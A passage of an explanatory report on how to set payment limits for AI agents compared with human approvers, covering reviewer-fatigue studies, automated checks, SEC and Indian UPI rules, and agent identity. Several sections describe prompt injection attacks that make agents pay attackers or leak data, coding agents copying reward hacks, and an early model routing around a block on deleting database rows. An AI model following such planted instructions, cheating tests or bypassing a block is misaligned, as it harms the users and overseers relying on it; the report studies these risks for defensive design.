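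Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on what the approval screen shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

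They gave 80 volunteers requests of this kind, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers among four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests stopped | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
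| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The better screens took about twice as long to read as the short description, and reviewers turned down somewhat more good requests with them.

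A clear display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, Microsoft's experimental agent. In the first, ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. One participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were two. For the last study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. People judged 77% of results correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

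General warnings do little to help people notice errors. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One travel agent, for example, inflated a price to steer the user towards another company. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of people had noticed a problem. This rose to 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. The study measured what people noticed, not what they would have approved.

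Web browsers had the same problem long before agents. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study, found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of the sites were dangerous, a weakness it shares with any approval rate.

### Asking less often

Asking for approval less often reduces fatigue, but this seems to help only up to a point. According to Anthropic's figures, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could build up.

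Yan's experiment is also discouraging, because nothing in its results suggests that fewer requests made people more vigilant. For a second group of participants, a model handled eight necessary actions, which left ten requests instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that decided on all 18 requests. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions referred to them. Yan added people to this third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

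The wholesaler still gains from a threshold that spares the clerk from reviewing $640 invoices, provided that the clerk spends the time saved on the remaining drafts. A clerk who spends three minutes on a draft and its evidence should catch more errors than one who glances at it. If the company gives the clerk other work instead, the shorter queue saves wages but may not help the clerk catch any more errors.

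### Approving a plan or a batch

Another way to reduce requests is to ask for approval of a whole plan. Claude Code's users do push back on plans, but a wrong plan can look convincing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old and weak model, for six simulated everyday tasks. In one task the user wanted two currency trades. The agent's plan put both into a single step, and because the software could carry out only one action per step, it always dropped one of them. Of the people who could read the plan but not edit it, only 11% in one group and 20% in another distrusted it.

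Letting people edit the plan didn't help much. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got both trades done correctly. Editing also made good plans worse. When the agent carried out a simple alarm-setting task alone, it succeeded 95% of the time with its original plan and 75% of the time after people had the chance to edit it. The currency error was subtle, since people had to remember a rule from the tutorial to spot it, but people who approve payments also have to know how the system will turn an instruction into a transfer.

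For payments, a plan has a further weakness. "Pay this week's matched invoices" contains no account numbers or final amounts, so the payments that follow are still autonomous. A finished batch is better. For example, the agent prepares 40 payments, and the clerk sees the payee, account and amount on every line before confirming them together. Each payment is then interactive, and the clerk reviews them in one sitting instead of being interrupted 40 times. However, the clerk could miss one wrong line among 39 correct ones, so the screen should put unusual lines at the top and require a separate decision on each.

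### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A company can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors, as Anthropic did. The wholesaler's payment system could add a few false drafts to the clerk's queue, such as a duplicate of last month's invoice, a supplier's name with a changed account number or a bill for more boxes than the company received. The system must not send these drafts, even if the clerk approves them. It would record the clerk's decision and then tell the clerk that the draft was a test.

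The test drafts have to be rare, or the clerk will start to expect them and the measured catch rate will be too high. But rare tests give imprecise results. If the clerk sees 200 drafts a month and two are tests, the company has 24 results after a year. A clerk who stops 14 of them has a measured catch rate of 58%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to rank two fairly good clerks. The company can pool results from several approvers doing similar work to get a more precise average.

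The planted errors should also vary in difficulty. In the scalex.dev game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 52.5% of those disguised by a familiar script name, even though the log above the prompt showed the malicious part. A company that plants only absurd amounts won't learn whether its clerk catches less obvious errors.

Tests of whether people catch errors should also count the good drafts they reject, because a clerk who rejects everything catches every error but leaves suppliers unpaid. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

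Staff should know that the company uses test drafts, but not when. Secret tests would make approvers feel spied on, and Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them. The company can then use the test results instead of a guess when it calculates the approval threshold.

### Automated checks alongside people

A person and an automated check together can catch fewer errors than their separate catch rates suggest. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%, which was lower than their catch rate for dangerous commands in general. If either the check or a tester could have blocked a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above the 89% for the check alone.

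The check can't replace the person everywhere either. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version missed most cases of overstepping when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

The software and the person approving a payment should therefore check for different things. Software can compare account numbers, add up lines and search for duplicates without fatigue. The clerk may know that the company cancelled the order by phone, or that the supplier never agreed to a higher price. The screen should show the clerk what the software found wrong and leave out the row of green ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that such ticks contributed to their participants' false confidence.

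It also matters whether the software blocks a bad action or only asks about it. In the second group of Yan's experiment, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants for a decision, and they approved almost half of them. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracked where each file's contents had come from and blocked any action that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't verify. With one of their two agents, blocking reduced the share of attacks in which harmful actions went ahead from 43.3% to 5%, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

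An account number that doesn't match the supplier's record is a clear enough fault for software to block the payment. Because a tired clerk can click past a warning, the software can instead hold the payment until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file.

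## Why might an autonomous action have a lower limit than the same action by a person?

The wholesaler's agent can pay up to $1,000 alone, while the clerk can confirm payments of up to $10,000. The obvious reason is that nobody checks the agent's payment just before it goes out. How much this matters depends on what share of wrong payments the clerk would have stopped. If a reviewer stops 75% of them, removing the review quadruples the losses they cause. If the reviewer stops only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the losses rise by about 16%. Losing such a weak check can't justify a limit ten times lower, so other differences between agents and people would have to justify it.

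### Speed and volume

An agent can make many more payments than a person before anyone notices a problem. Say the wholesaler has a second agent that refunds customers, with a cap of $200 per refund. It can make 60 refunds an hour, and nobody discovers a fault for eight hours. If every refund in that time is wrong and for the full amount, the exposure is

$200 × 60 × 8 = $96,000.

An employee with the same cap who makes 10 refunds an hour can refund up to $16,000 in an eight-hour day. The company could hold the agent to that total by cutting its cap to about $33, which is $16,000 divided by 480 refunds. Or it could leave the cap at $200 and stop the agent once the day's refunds total $16,000.

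| Setting | Exposure over eight hours | The same, if a fault sends 600 refunds an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, $200 cap | $16,000 | Not possible by hand |
| Agent, $200 cap | $96,000 | $960,000 |
| Agent, $33 cap | $15,840 | $158,400 |
| Agent, $200 cap and $16,000 a day in total | $16,000 | $16,000 |

The cumulative limit is usually better. A $33 cap would send most refunds to an employee for approval, whereas the cumulative limit has no effect on an ordinary day, when the agent might make 40 refunds averaging $90, for a total of $3,600. The company could even lower the daily limit to $6,000, which would put the agent's exposure well below the employee's. The cumulative limit also holds if the estimate of the agent's speed is wrong, as the last column shows.

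The daily limit on total refunds has two weaknesses besides resetting every day. Once wrong refunds have used up the total, customers with genuine claims have to wait. The limit would also allow a single wrong refund of $15,000, so the company still needs the $200 cap.

The company can also change the other two numbers in the calculation. An agent that may make only 10 refunds an hour has the same exposure as the employee, and few customers mind waiting until the afternoon for a refund. An alarm that stops the agent within an hour reduces the exposure to $12,000.

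All these figures describe the worst case. Speed matters much less for ordinary mistakes, because about 40 customers a day ask for refunds whether the agent or a person pays them. If the agent gets one in a hundred wrong, working faster doesn't add to the loss. Speed is dangerous when a fault or a fraudster creates payments that nobody asked for.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A well-documented case of a fast, repeated error occurred on August 1, 2012, when software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted stock orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found when it investigated.

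Knight had written new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and it never retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

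Those trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped few of them. Knight also had a cumulative limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in the 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the cumulative limit would have stopped the program within about a second if Knight had connected it.

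Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but these weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. When technicians tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

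The Knight case shows that human monitoring can achieve little when a program repeats an error thousands of times a minute. Knight's program was ordinary software with no AI model, so the case is not evidence of how often AI agents make mistakes.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had foreseen this kind of loss. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the Market Access Rule, includes a calculation much like the one for refunds, in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

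The rule therefore requires brokers to apply their limits before an order reaches the market. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that are too large or too far from a sensible price, whether judged one at a time or over a short period. With narrow exceptions, the broker alone must control these checks, so a customer can't loosen them. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

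These controls are similar to those on the wholesaler's invoice agent, but the rule doesn't set lower limits for software than for people. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. The checks must be automatic unless the whole trade is manual, as when a broker on the exchange floor takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. The rule doesn't set dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own and must be able to explain the choice.

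The rule is therefore a good reason to set automatic limits that take effect before a payment goes through, but a weak reason to give an agent a lower limit than a person who pays through the same system.

### One error in many places

Copies of an agent that run on the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake on the same day, whereas clerks who each make occasional mistakes will mostly make different ones. For example, if a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, every copy might read the customer number as the amount.

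When errors share a cause, the worst day changes more than the average one. Suppose a wholesaler makes 50 payments of $200 a day, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. It loses $200 a day on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, five or more payments will be wrong on only about one day in 300. If they all have the same cause, all 50 payments will be wrong on an average of one day in 50, losing the company $10,000 that day, and there will be no errors on the other days.

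Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of coding agents cheated on a test after seeing that a system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat.

Correlated errors are a reason to share one cumulative limit among all copies of an agent. If ten copies each have a daily limit of $16,000, the company's exposure is $160,000 a day, even if the finance manager intended a lower total. SEC staff similarly tell brokers that a firm running several separate control systems has to coordinate them.

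A lower cap on each payment helps much less, because it limits the size of the agent's correct payments as well as its wrong ones.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent can read white text on a white background that a clerk can't see, so it is vulnerable to a form of prompt injection that doesn't affect people. Errors can also spread, because one planted instruction can take over any agent that reads the page, as Anthropic warns in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.

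Wrong payments are also larger when they result from an attack. When an agent misreads an invoice by accident, the error is usually small because most invoices are small. An attacker will aim just below the cap, like the fraudster with the $950 invoices, until the cumulative limit stops the payments. The company should therefore expect a successful attack to cost it the full cumulative limit, not the value of an average invoice.

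How often attacks succeed depends on the system. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of coding agents available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. In each scenario, the agent came across planted instructions while doing a task. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have been irreversible and harmful in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

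It tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, each with and without the automated check that reviews the agent's actions.

| System | Attacks that succeeded with the check on | With the check off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% means 42 successes in 720 attempts. The model was much less vulnerable with its automated check on, but still more vulnerable than the Claude models were without theirs.

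All 720 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and repeated runs of the same attack aren't independent tests. If each scenario counts as one test, the true rate could be as high as about one in 24. Anthropic also paid for the comparison and sells one of the two products. OpenAI had released a newer version of its check by the time the results came out, and Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, which left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions.

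Other tests of the same automated check had worse results. Anthropic reports that the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and that the check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

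Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Claude Opus 5's system card reports a test that used attacks people devised in a public competition, some of them aimed at unintended payments. Against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, while an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The wholesaler's agent reads whatever arrives in its mailbox, so a fraudster can make 15 attempts by sending 15 emails.

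None of these tests involved an invoice agent, but criminals have already tried to make agents pay. The security company Zscaler found a website that posed as software documentation and contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 different models, four made the payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

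No sensible cap would have stopped the $3 payment, but a list of permitted payees would have, because the attacker wasn't on it. Prompt injection is therefore a strong reason for a low limit if an agent can pay anyone, and a much weaker one if it can pay only accounts that a person has entered.

### Misread intent

A person paying a bill knows what they want to pay, but an agent can misread a request. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked.

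An agent can also act as if it had permission when it doesn't. Anthropic describes an early version of Claude Opus 5 that tried to delete rows from a live database. When a rule blocked the deletion, the model found a way around it instead of handing the task back to the user. An analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the deletion as approved, although the user had never approved it. Researchers found the case by searching records that their monitoring had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common this behavior is.

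A lower limit reduces how much it can cost the company when an AI agent misunderstands a request, although it doesn't make the misunderstanding less likely. This risk justifies a lower limit for open-ended requests, such as finding a new packaging supplier. It provides little reason for one when the agent pays invoices that match a purchase order, because the order already records what the company wanted.

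### The case against a lower limit

People get deceived too, and the site with the $3 licence key also tried to trick human developers. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. Americans reported $3 billion in such losses for 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, most of it sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. These losses make it hard to treat a person's payment as the safe standard, although the total isn't an error rate because it doesn't show how many payments went out correctly.

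People can also make very large mistakes when no fraud is involved. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), found that a single pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible, and that the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Hard limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million.

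A trader entered the sale directly and saw the warnings. The only controls that helped were the ones the trader couldn't click past. A company that sets strict limits for its agent but gives its staff only warnings is not protected against a sale like this one.

An agent may also be more accurate than a person at routine work, since it doesn't get tired. If the agent wrongly pays one invoice in 400 and the clerk one in 100, a lower limit for the agent shifts work to the less accurate clerk. This doesn't apply if the agent still drafts the payments that the clerk makes.

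A very low limit can increase losses by giving the clerk too much to approve. Suppose ten of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly invoices would lead to wrong payments totaling $10,400, with eight averaging $300 and two averaging $4,000. With a $33 limit, the clerk has to approve about 50 drafts a day. If the clerk skims them and stops 14% of the errors, the company loses about $8,900 a month.

With a $1,000 limit, the agent pays the small invoices alone, and the company loses the full $2,400 on the wrong ones. But the clerk now reviews only the large drafts, and if the extra time raises the clerk's catch rate to 50%, the total loss is $6,400. The limit reduces the total loss as long as the catch rate for large drafts rises from 14% to just over 18%.

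That is a small improvement, but it isn't guaranteed, since Yan's participants were no more vigilant when they had fewer requests to decide.

### When an agent's limit can be as high as a person's, or higher

Most of the reasons for a lower limit depend on how the company has set up the agent. The same limit for both is reasonable if all of the following are true:

- The agent can pay only suppliers and account numbers that a person has entered, which blocks most payments to attackers.
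- The amount comes from a record that the agent can't change, such as a signed order, so there is little intent to misread.
- The payment system enforces one cumulative limit for all copies of the agent before each payment goes out.
- An alarm or a person can stop a run of wrong payments before the losses exceed what an employee could cause.
- On the same kind of payment, the agent loses no more money per $1,000 paid than the employee does.

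The last condition is the hardest to establish, because the company must measure both. Until it has, a lower limit is a reasonable precaution for a new agent, just as a new employee might start with a small one.

A higher limit for the agent can make sense when the employee's limit exists for reasons that apply mainly to people. Many companies keep a junior clerk's limit low partly because a clerk could pay a friend. An agent that can pay only the landlord, only $9,000 and only on the first of the month can't do that, so the company can let it make the payment even if the clerk's limit is $500. Banks have long paid rent this way through standing orders. If the landlord's next invoice is for $9,400, the agent should draft the payment and leave it for a person to approve. Transfers between the company's own accounts can also have a high limit, because the company can send a mistaken one back.

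## What limits are in use for payments with and without a person's approval?

India already has separate limits for payments that an account holder confirms and payments made without confirmation. These limits apply on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the network Indians use to pay shops and each other by phone. UPI handled more than 24.5 billion payments in August 2026, according to Sakhuja's *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*.

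Normally the account holder enters a secret PIN for each payment, and nobody can stop the payment after that. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the network, limits a normal payment to ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees, or about $1,050). Since September 2025, verified merchants in categories such as insurance and travel can receive up to ₹5 lakh, according to Simpliance's *Circular regarding addendum to OC 185 A* (2025). Banks may set lower limits, according to Mint's *UPI transaction limits explained*. The State Bank of India's (SBI) standard limit is ₹1 lakh per payment and ₹1 lakh per day.

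### UPI Circle: paying from someone else's account

In UPI Circle, which NPCI launched in August 2024, an account holder can let up to five other people pay from the account. NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024) explains that the service is for people who still depend on cash because they don't manage money through their own account.

Suppose a shop owner lets an assistant make UPI payments. Under "partial delegation", the assistant scans a seller's code and enters the amount, the owner completes the payment with a PIN, and the ordinary UPI limits apply. Under "full delegation", the assistant completes payments alone, up to ₹5,000 (about $53) each and ₹15,000 a month, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024).

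The assistant's cap of ₹5,000 per purchase is a twentieth of the ordinary limit, but its monthly cap of ₹15,000 is much stricter. An SBI customer who enters a PIN can pay out ₹1 lakh every day, or ₹30 lakh in 30 days, which is 200 times the assistant's monthly cap. The assistant can still make a purchase of a useful size, but it reaches the monthly cap after three purchases of ₹5,000.

During the first 24 hours, both kinds of delegation have a daily limit of ₹5,000, so the higher ordinary limits aren't available even for payments the owner approves with a PIN. The circular gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a fraudster who has talked someone into adding a stranger would try to take as much as possible at once.

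When the assistant pays alone, the payment is still interactive because a person makes it, but it has a lower limit because the account holder hasn't confirmed it. Limits are also low for UPI Lite, a version of UPI for small payments, which account holders make themselves without entering a PIN. SBI limits these payments to ₹1,000 each, from a balance of at most ₹5,000. UPI's limits therefore depend on whether the account holder has proved their identity, not just on whether a person has looked at the payment.

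### The same caps for software

On October 8, 2025, NPCI issued circular 201-B, which extended UPI Circle to connected devices and software. It covers smart watches, televisions and AI-based software, according to the lawyer Namrata Dubey in *UPI on Internet of Things*. The law firm Khaitan & Co describes the circular as a foundation for payments by AI agents.

Software has the same limits as a person who pays alone: ₹5,000 per payment, ₹15,000 a month and ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours. However, software can pay only merchants in India, while a human delegate can also pay individuals. An account holder can link at most five devices or programs.

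NPCI therefore lets software spend as much as a trusted person but gives it a narrower choice of payees. This is sensible for an agent that hidden instructions might mislead, because the agent can't send money straight to a stranger's personal account. But it can still pay any merchant in India, including dishonest ones, and that is a far wider group than the wholesaler's list of known suppliers.

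The monthly cap also applies to each device separately. Five linked programs could together spend ₹75,000 a month, and if all five ran on the same faulty model, they might well reach their caps in the same month. NPCI's rules revoke a delegation after six months without use, but this does not stop software that keeps making payments.

People may have little experience yet of how these caps work for AI agents. Only devices and software that NPCI has authorised can join, and at first only a limited group of users has access. Khaitan & Co noted that NPCI hadn't published a list of permitted devices, and in 2026 Dubey still found it unclear which ones would qualify.

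### Recurring payments

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, allows larger payments without approval when the customer has chosen the payee in advance. Its *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since April 21, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI.

A customer who registers a mandate for electricity bills must pass an extra identity check, such as entering a UPI PIN, at registration and again for the first payment. One check is enough if the two happen together. The mandate must state how long it is valid. Because the bills vary, the customer can also set a maximum for each payment.

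The electricity company can then collect up to ₹15,000 at a time without another identity check. For insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, the limit is ₹1 lakh. The customer must pass the check again for each payment above these limits.

At least 24 hours before each payment, the bank or card issuer must tell the customer the merchant's name, the amount and the time of the debit. The customer can then opt out of that payment or cancel the whole mandate. Only automatic top-ups of road-toll tags and transit cards don't require this notice.

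The notice contains much of what a reviewer would see in a draft, but a recurring payment goes ahead unless the customer objects. By contrast, under partial delegation in Google Pay, the account holder must accept a payment request within ten minutes, according to Google's *Pocket Money on UPI Circle*. People miss many errors even when the software makes them click something, so a notice they can ignore probably stops fewer. It should work best for errors that stand out, such as an electricity bill for ten times the usual amount.

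The ₹15,000 limit is three times what a software delegate can pay in a single payment. The difference is reasonable because the customer knows the merchant, expects the bill and has a day to stop it. But RBI sets no monthly total. Its section on limits is titled "Transaction limits and velocity check". A velocity check usually restricts how often payments can occur, but the section gives only amounts per payment.

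Customers' other spending limits don't apply to these mandates either. Someone who lowers a card's limit to ₹2,000 will still pay a ₹12,000 insurance premium under an existing mandate. Draft rules that RBI published in November 2026 would require banks to offer a "stop switch" that immediately blocks payments out of an account, but existing recurring mandates would continue, according to Panda (2026), in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. This exception would prevent an insurance policy from lapsing by accident. But to stop an agent that was paying under such a mandate, the customer would have to cancel the mandate as well as use the switch. The draft is open for comment until December 14.

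### How the recurring limit rose

RBI introduced its rules for recurring card payments in August 2019 and extended them to UPI in January 2020. By early 2022, payments of up to ₹5,000 needed no identity check after the first payment in a series. RBI raised this limit to ₹15,000 in June 2022. Its *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions* (2022) attributes the increase to a review of how the rules were working and of "the protection available to customers", but gives no figures for fraud, complaints or losses.

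In December 2023 RBI raised the limit to ₹1 lakh for the three special categories, and NPCI then changed its UPI rules to match. The 2026 rules replaced eight earlier circulars but kept both amounts, so the general limit has stayed the same for more than four years.

The 2026 rules give no reason for the higher limit on these three categories. Premiums and credit card bills can easily exceed ₹15,000, so under the lower limit these automatic payments would often need a person's approval. A mistaken payment is also probably easier to trace than one to a shop, because the money goes to a financial company that knows the customer.

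### Reserve Pay: a fixed pot of money

A customer can also set money aside for a merchant to collect in several payments. In Reserve Pay, the customer enters the PIN once to block up to ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, according to *UPI Reserve Pay*, documentation from the Indian payment company Razorpay. The merchant then takes the exact price of each order until the money runs out or the period ends. Razorpay demonstrates it in ChatGPT and Gemini, and suggests that a customer could reserve ₹2,000 a month and order groceries through a voice assistant. Pine Labs, another payment company, gives the same limits in its *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*.

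This limit is cumulative, with no separate cap on each payment, so one wrong order could use the full ₹10,000. That is twice what a software delegate in UPI Circle can spend at once. Over 90 days, however, the delegate could spend about ₹45,000, while the customer can lose at most ₹10,000 from a single Reserve Pay block. The limit also holds without anyone reading a payment log, because the merchant can't collect more until the customer enters the PIN again.

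### The Unified Agent Protocol is on hold

NPCI has been developing the Unified Agent Protocol, a standard for AI agents. It would register and verify agents and establish what each may do, according to Kawale (2026), *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*. NPCI would confirm that a payment request came from a trusted agent but wouldn't see what the agent had bought.

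Reuters reported on September 1, 2026 that the standard would let agents make small payments without approval for each one, and that NPCI would probably unveil it the following week at a conference in Mumbai (*India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The standard would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and Reserve Pay's limits of ₹10,000 and 90 days could change for agents (*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, Apetrei, 2026).

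The launch didn't happen. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that NPCI told the industry about the delay late the evening before. The standard needs RBI's clearance, and NPCI expected to spend a few months on user protection, rules for managing the technology, and liability when an agent misbehaves. The report relies on five unnamed people, and NPCI didn't respond to questions.

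By early December, no launch had yet been reported. At an industry event in late October, executives from Amazon Pay, Visa and the payment company Juspay were still calling for clear liability rules. The Juspay executive thought standards could emerge within 12 to 18 months (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*).

Sakhuja argues that India shouldn't simply apply its recurring-payment rules to shopping agents. A subscription has a known merchant, amount and date, but an agent that restocks a kitchen chooses all three. The 24-hour notice is also a problem, because an agent buying tonight's groceries can't wait until tomorrow. Sakhuja would instead limit each payment and the total, restrict the kinds of goods and merchants, and make the permission expire.

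The rules for recurring payments would suit some agents quite well, though. The Amazon Pay executive expects the first uses to include bill payments and subscription renewals, which have a known payee and a predictable amount.

### Limits in companies' own documents

Google Pay applies UPI Circle's limits to employees as well as family and friends. An employer can let an employee spend up to ₹15,000 a month without approval, or can approve every payment. For spending without approval, the employer must state the relationship and enter the employee's government ID number. To change the monthly limit, the employer has to remove the employee and set up the permission again, which is inconvenient but prevents accidental increases.

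Published amounts are harder to find for AI agents inside companies. FSI-AgentGov, the open project for financial firms, suggests a financial threshold of $10,000 for agents that a team shares and $5,000 for those that deal with customers. A supervisor must review any transaction above $25,000, and the treasury department must review every wire transfer. The rule for wires makes sense because they are hard to recover. The dollar amounts have weaker support. The template labels $10,000 "team appropriate" and $5,000 "conservative" but gives no calculation for either.

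### Which amounts are rules, and which have reasons

| Limit | Rule or default | Published reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle without the account holder's PIN: ₹5,000 per payment, ₹15,000 a month | NPCI rule; the account holder can choose a lower monthly limit | None in the 2024 circular |
| Software in UPI Circle: the same amounts | NPCI rule | To reduce the risks of automated payment, according to Dubey |
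| Recurring payments: ₹15,000 each | RBI rule; the customer can set a lower maximum for variable bills | RBI's 2022 review, without figures |
| Recurring payments in three categories: ₹1 lakh each | RBI rule | None in the 2026 rules |
| Reserve Pay: ₹10,000 for up to 90 days | "Standard" limit in Razorpay's documentation | None there |
| FSI-AgentGov: $5,000 or $10,000 | Suggested default | A brief label |

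Dubey's reason for the software caps can't explain their size, because NPCI chose the ₹5,000 and ₹15,000 limits for people in 2024, more than a year before it extended them to software. If automated payments carry extra risk, the software caps should arguably have been lower, unless NPCI thought that restricting software to domestic merchants was enough.

None of the reasons in the table includes an error rate or expected loss, whereas some European limits depend on measured fraud rates. The Indian rules show that a payment network can apply different limits according to who confirms a payment, but they are weak evidence that ₹5,000 or ₹15,000 is the right amount.

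They are also designed mainly for household spending. The wholesaler's $640 packaging bill is about ₹61,000, twelve times the most a software delegate may pay at once and four times the general limit for recurring payments. A company that wants its agent to pay ordinary supplier invoices has to work out its own limit.

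## How does a system tell an agent from a person and enforce different limits?

A separate cap for software, like the one on India's UPI, works only if the payment system can tell that software is paying. It often can't, because many agents log in as their owners. When OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking, it used an Instacart account that its owner had already logged in to, so the order came through like any of the owner's own.

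Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager, who may send up to $50,000, gives the invoice agent the manager's bank password. Every request then comes in the manager's name, so the bank applies the $50,000 limit to the agent too and can't hold it to $1,000. The agent's mistakes appear in the payment log as the manager's, and the only way to shut the agent out is to change the password. The bank could guess who is making a request from typing speed or the time of day, but a manager who pastes in account numbers at midnight would look like an agent.

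The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, describes the same gap. Users may have to share their credentials with agents, and services have no reliable common way to check who authorised an action, on what conditions and within what limits.

### A token that names the person and the agent

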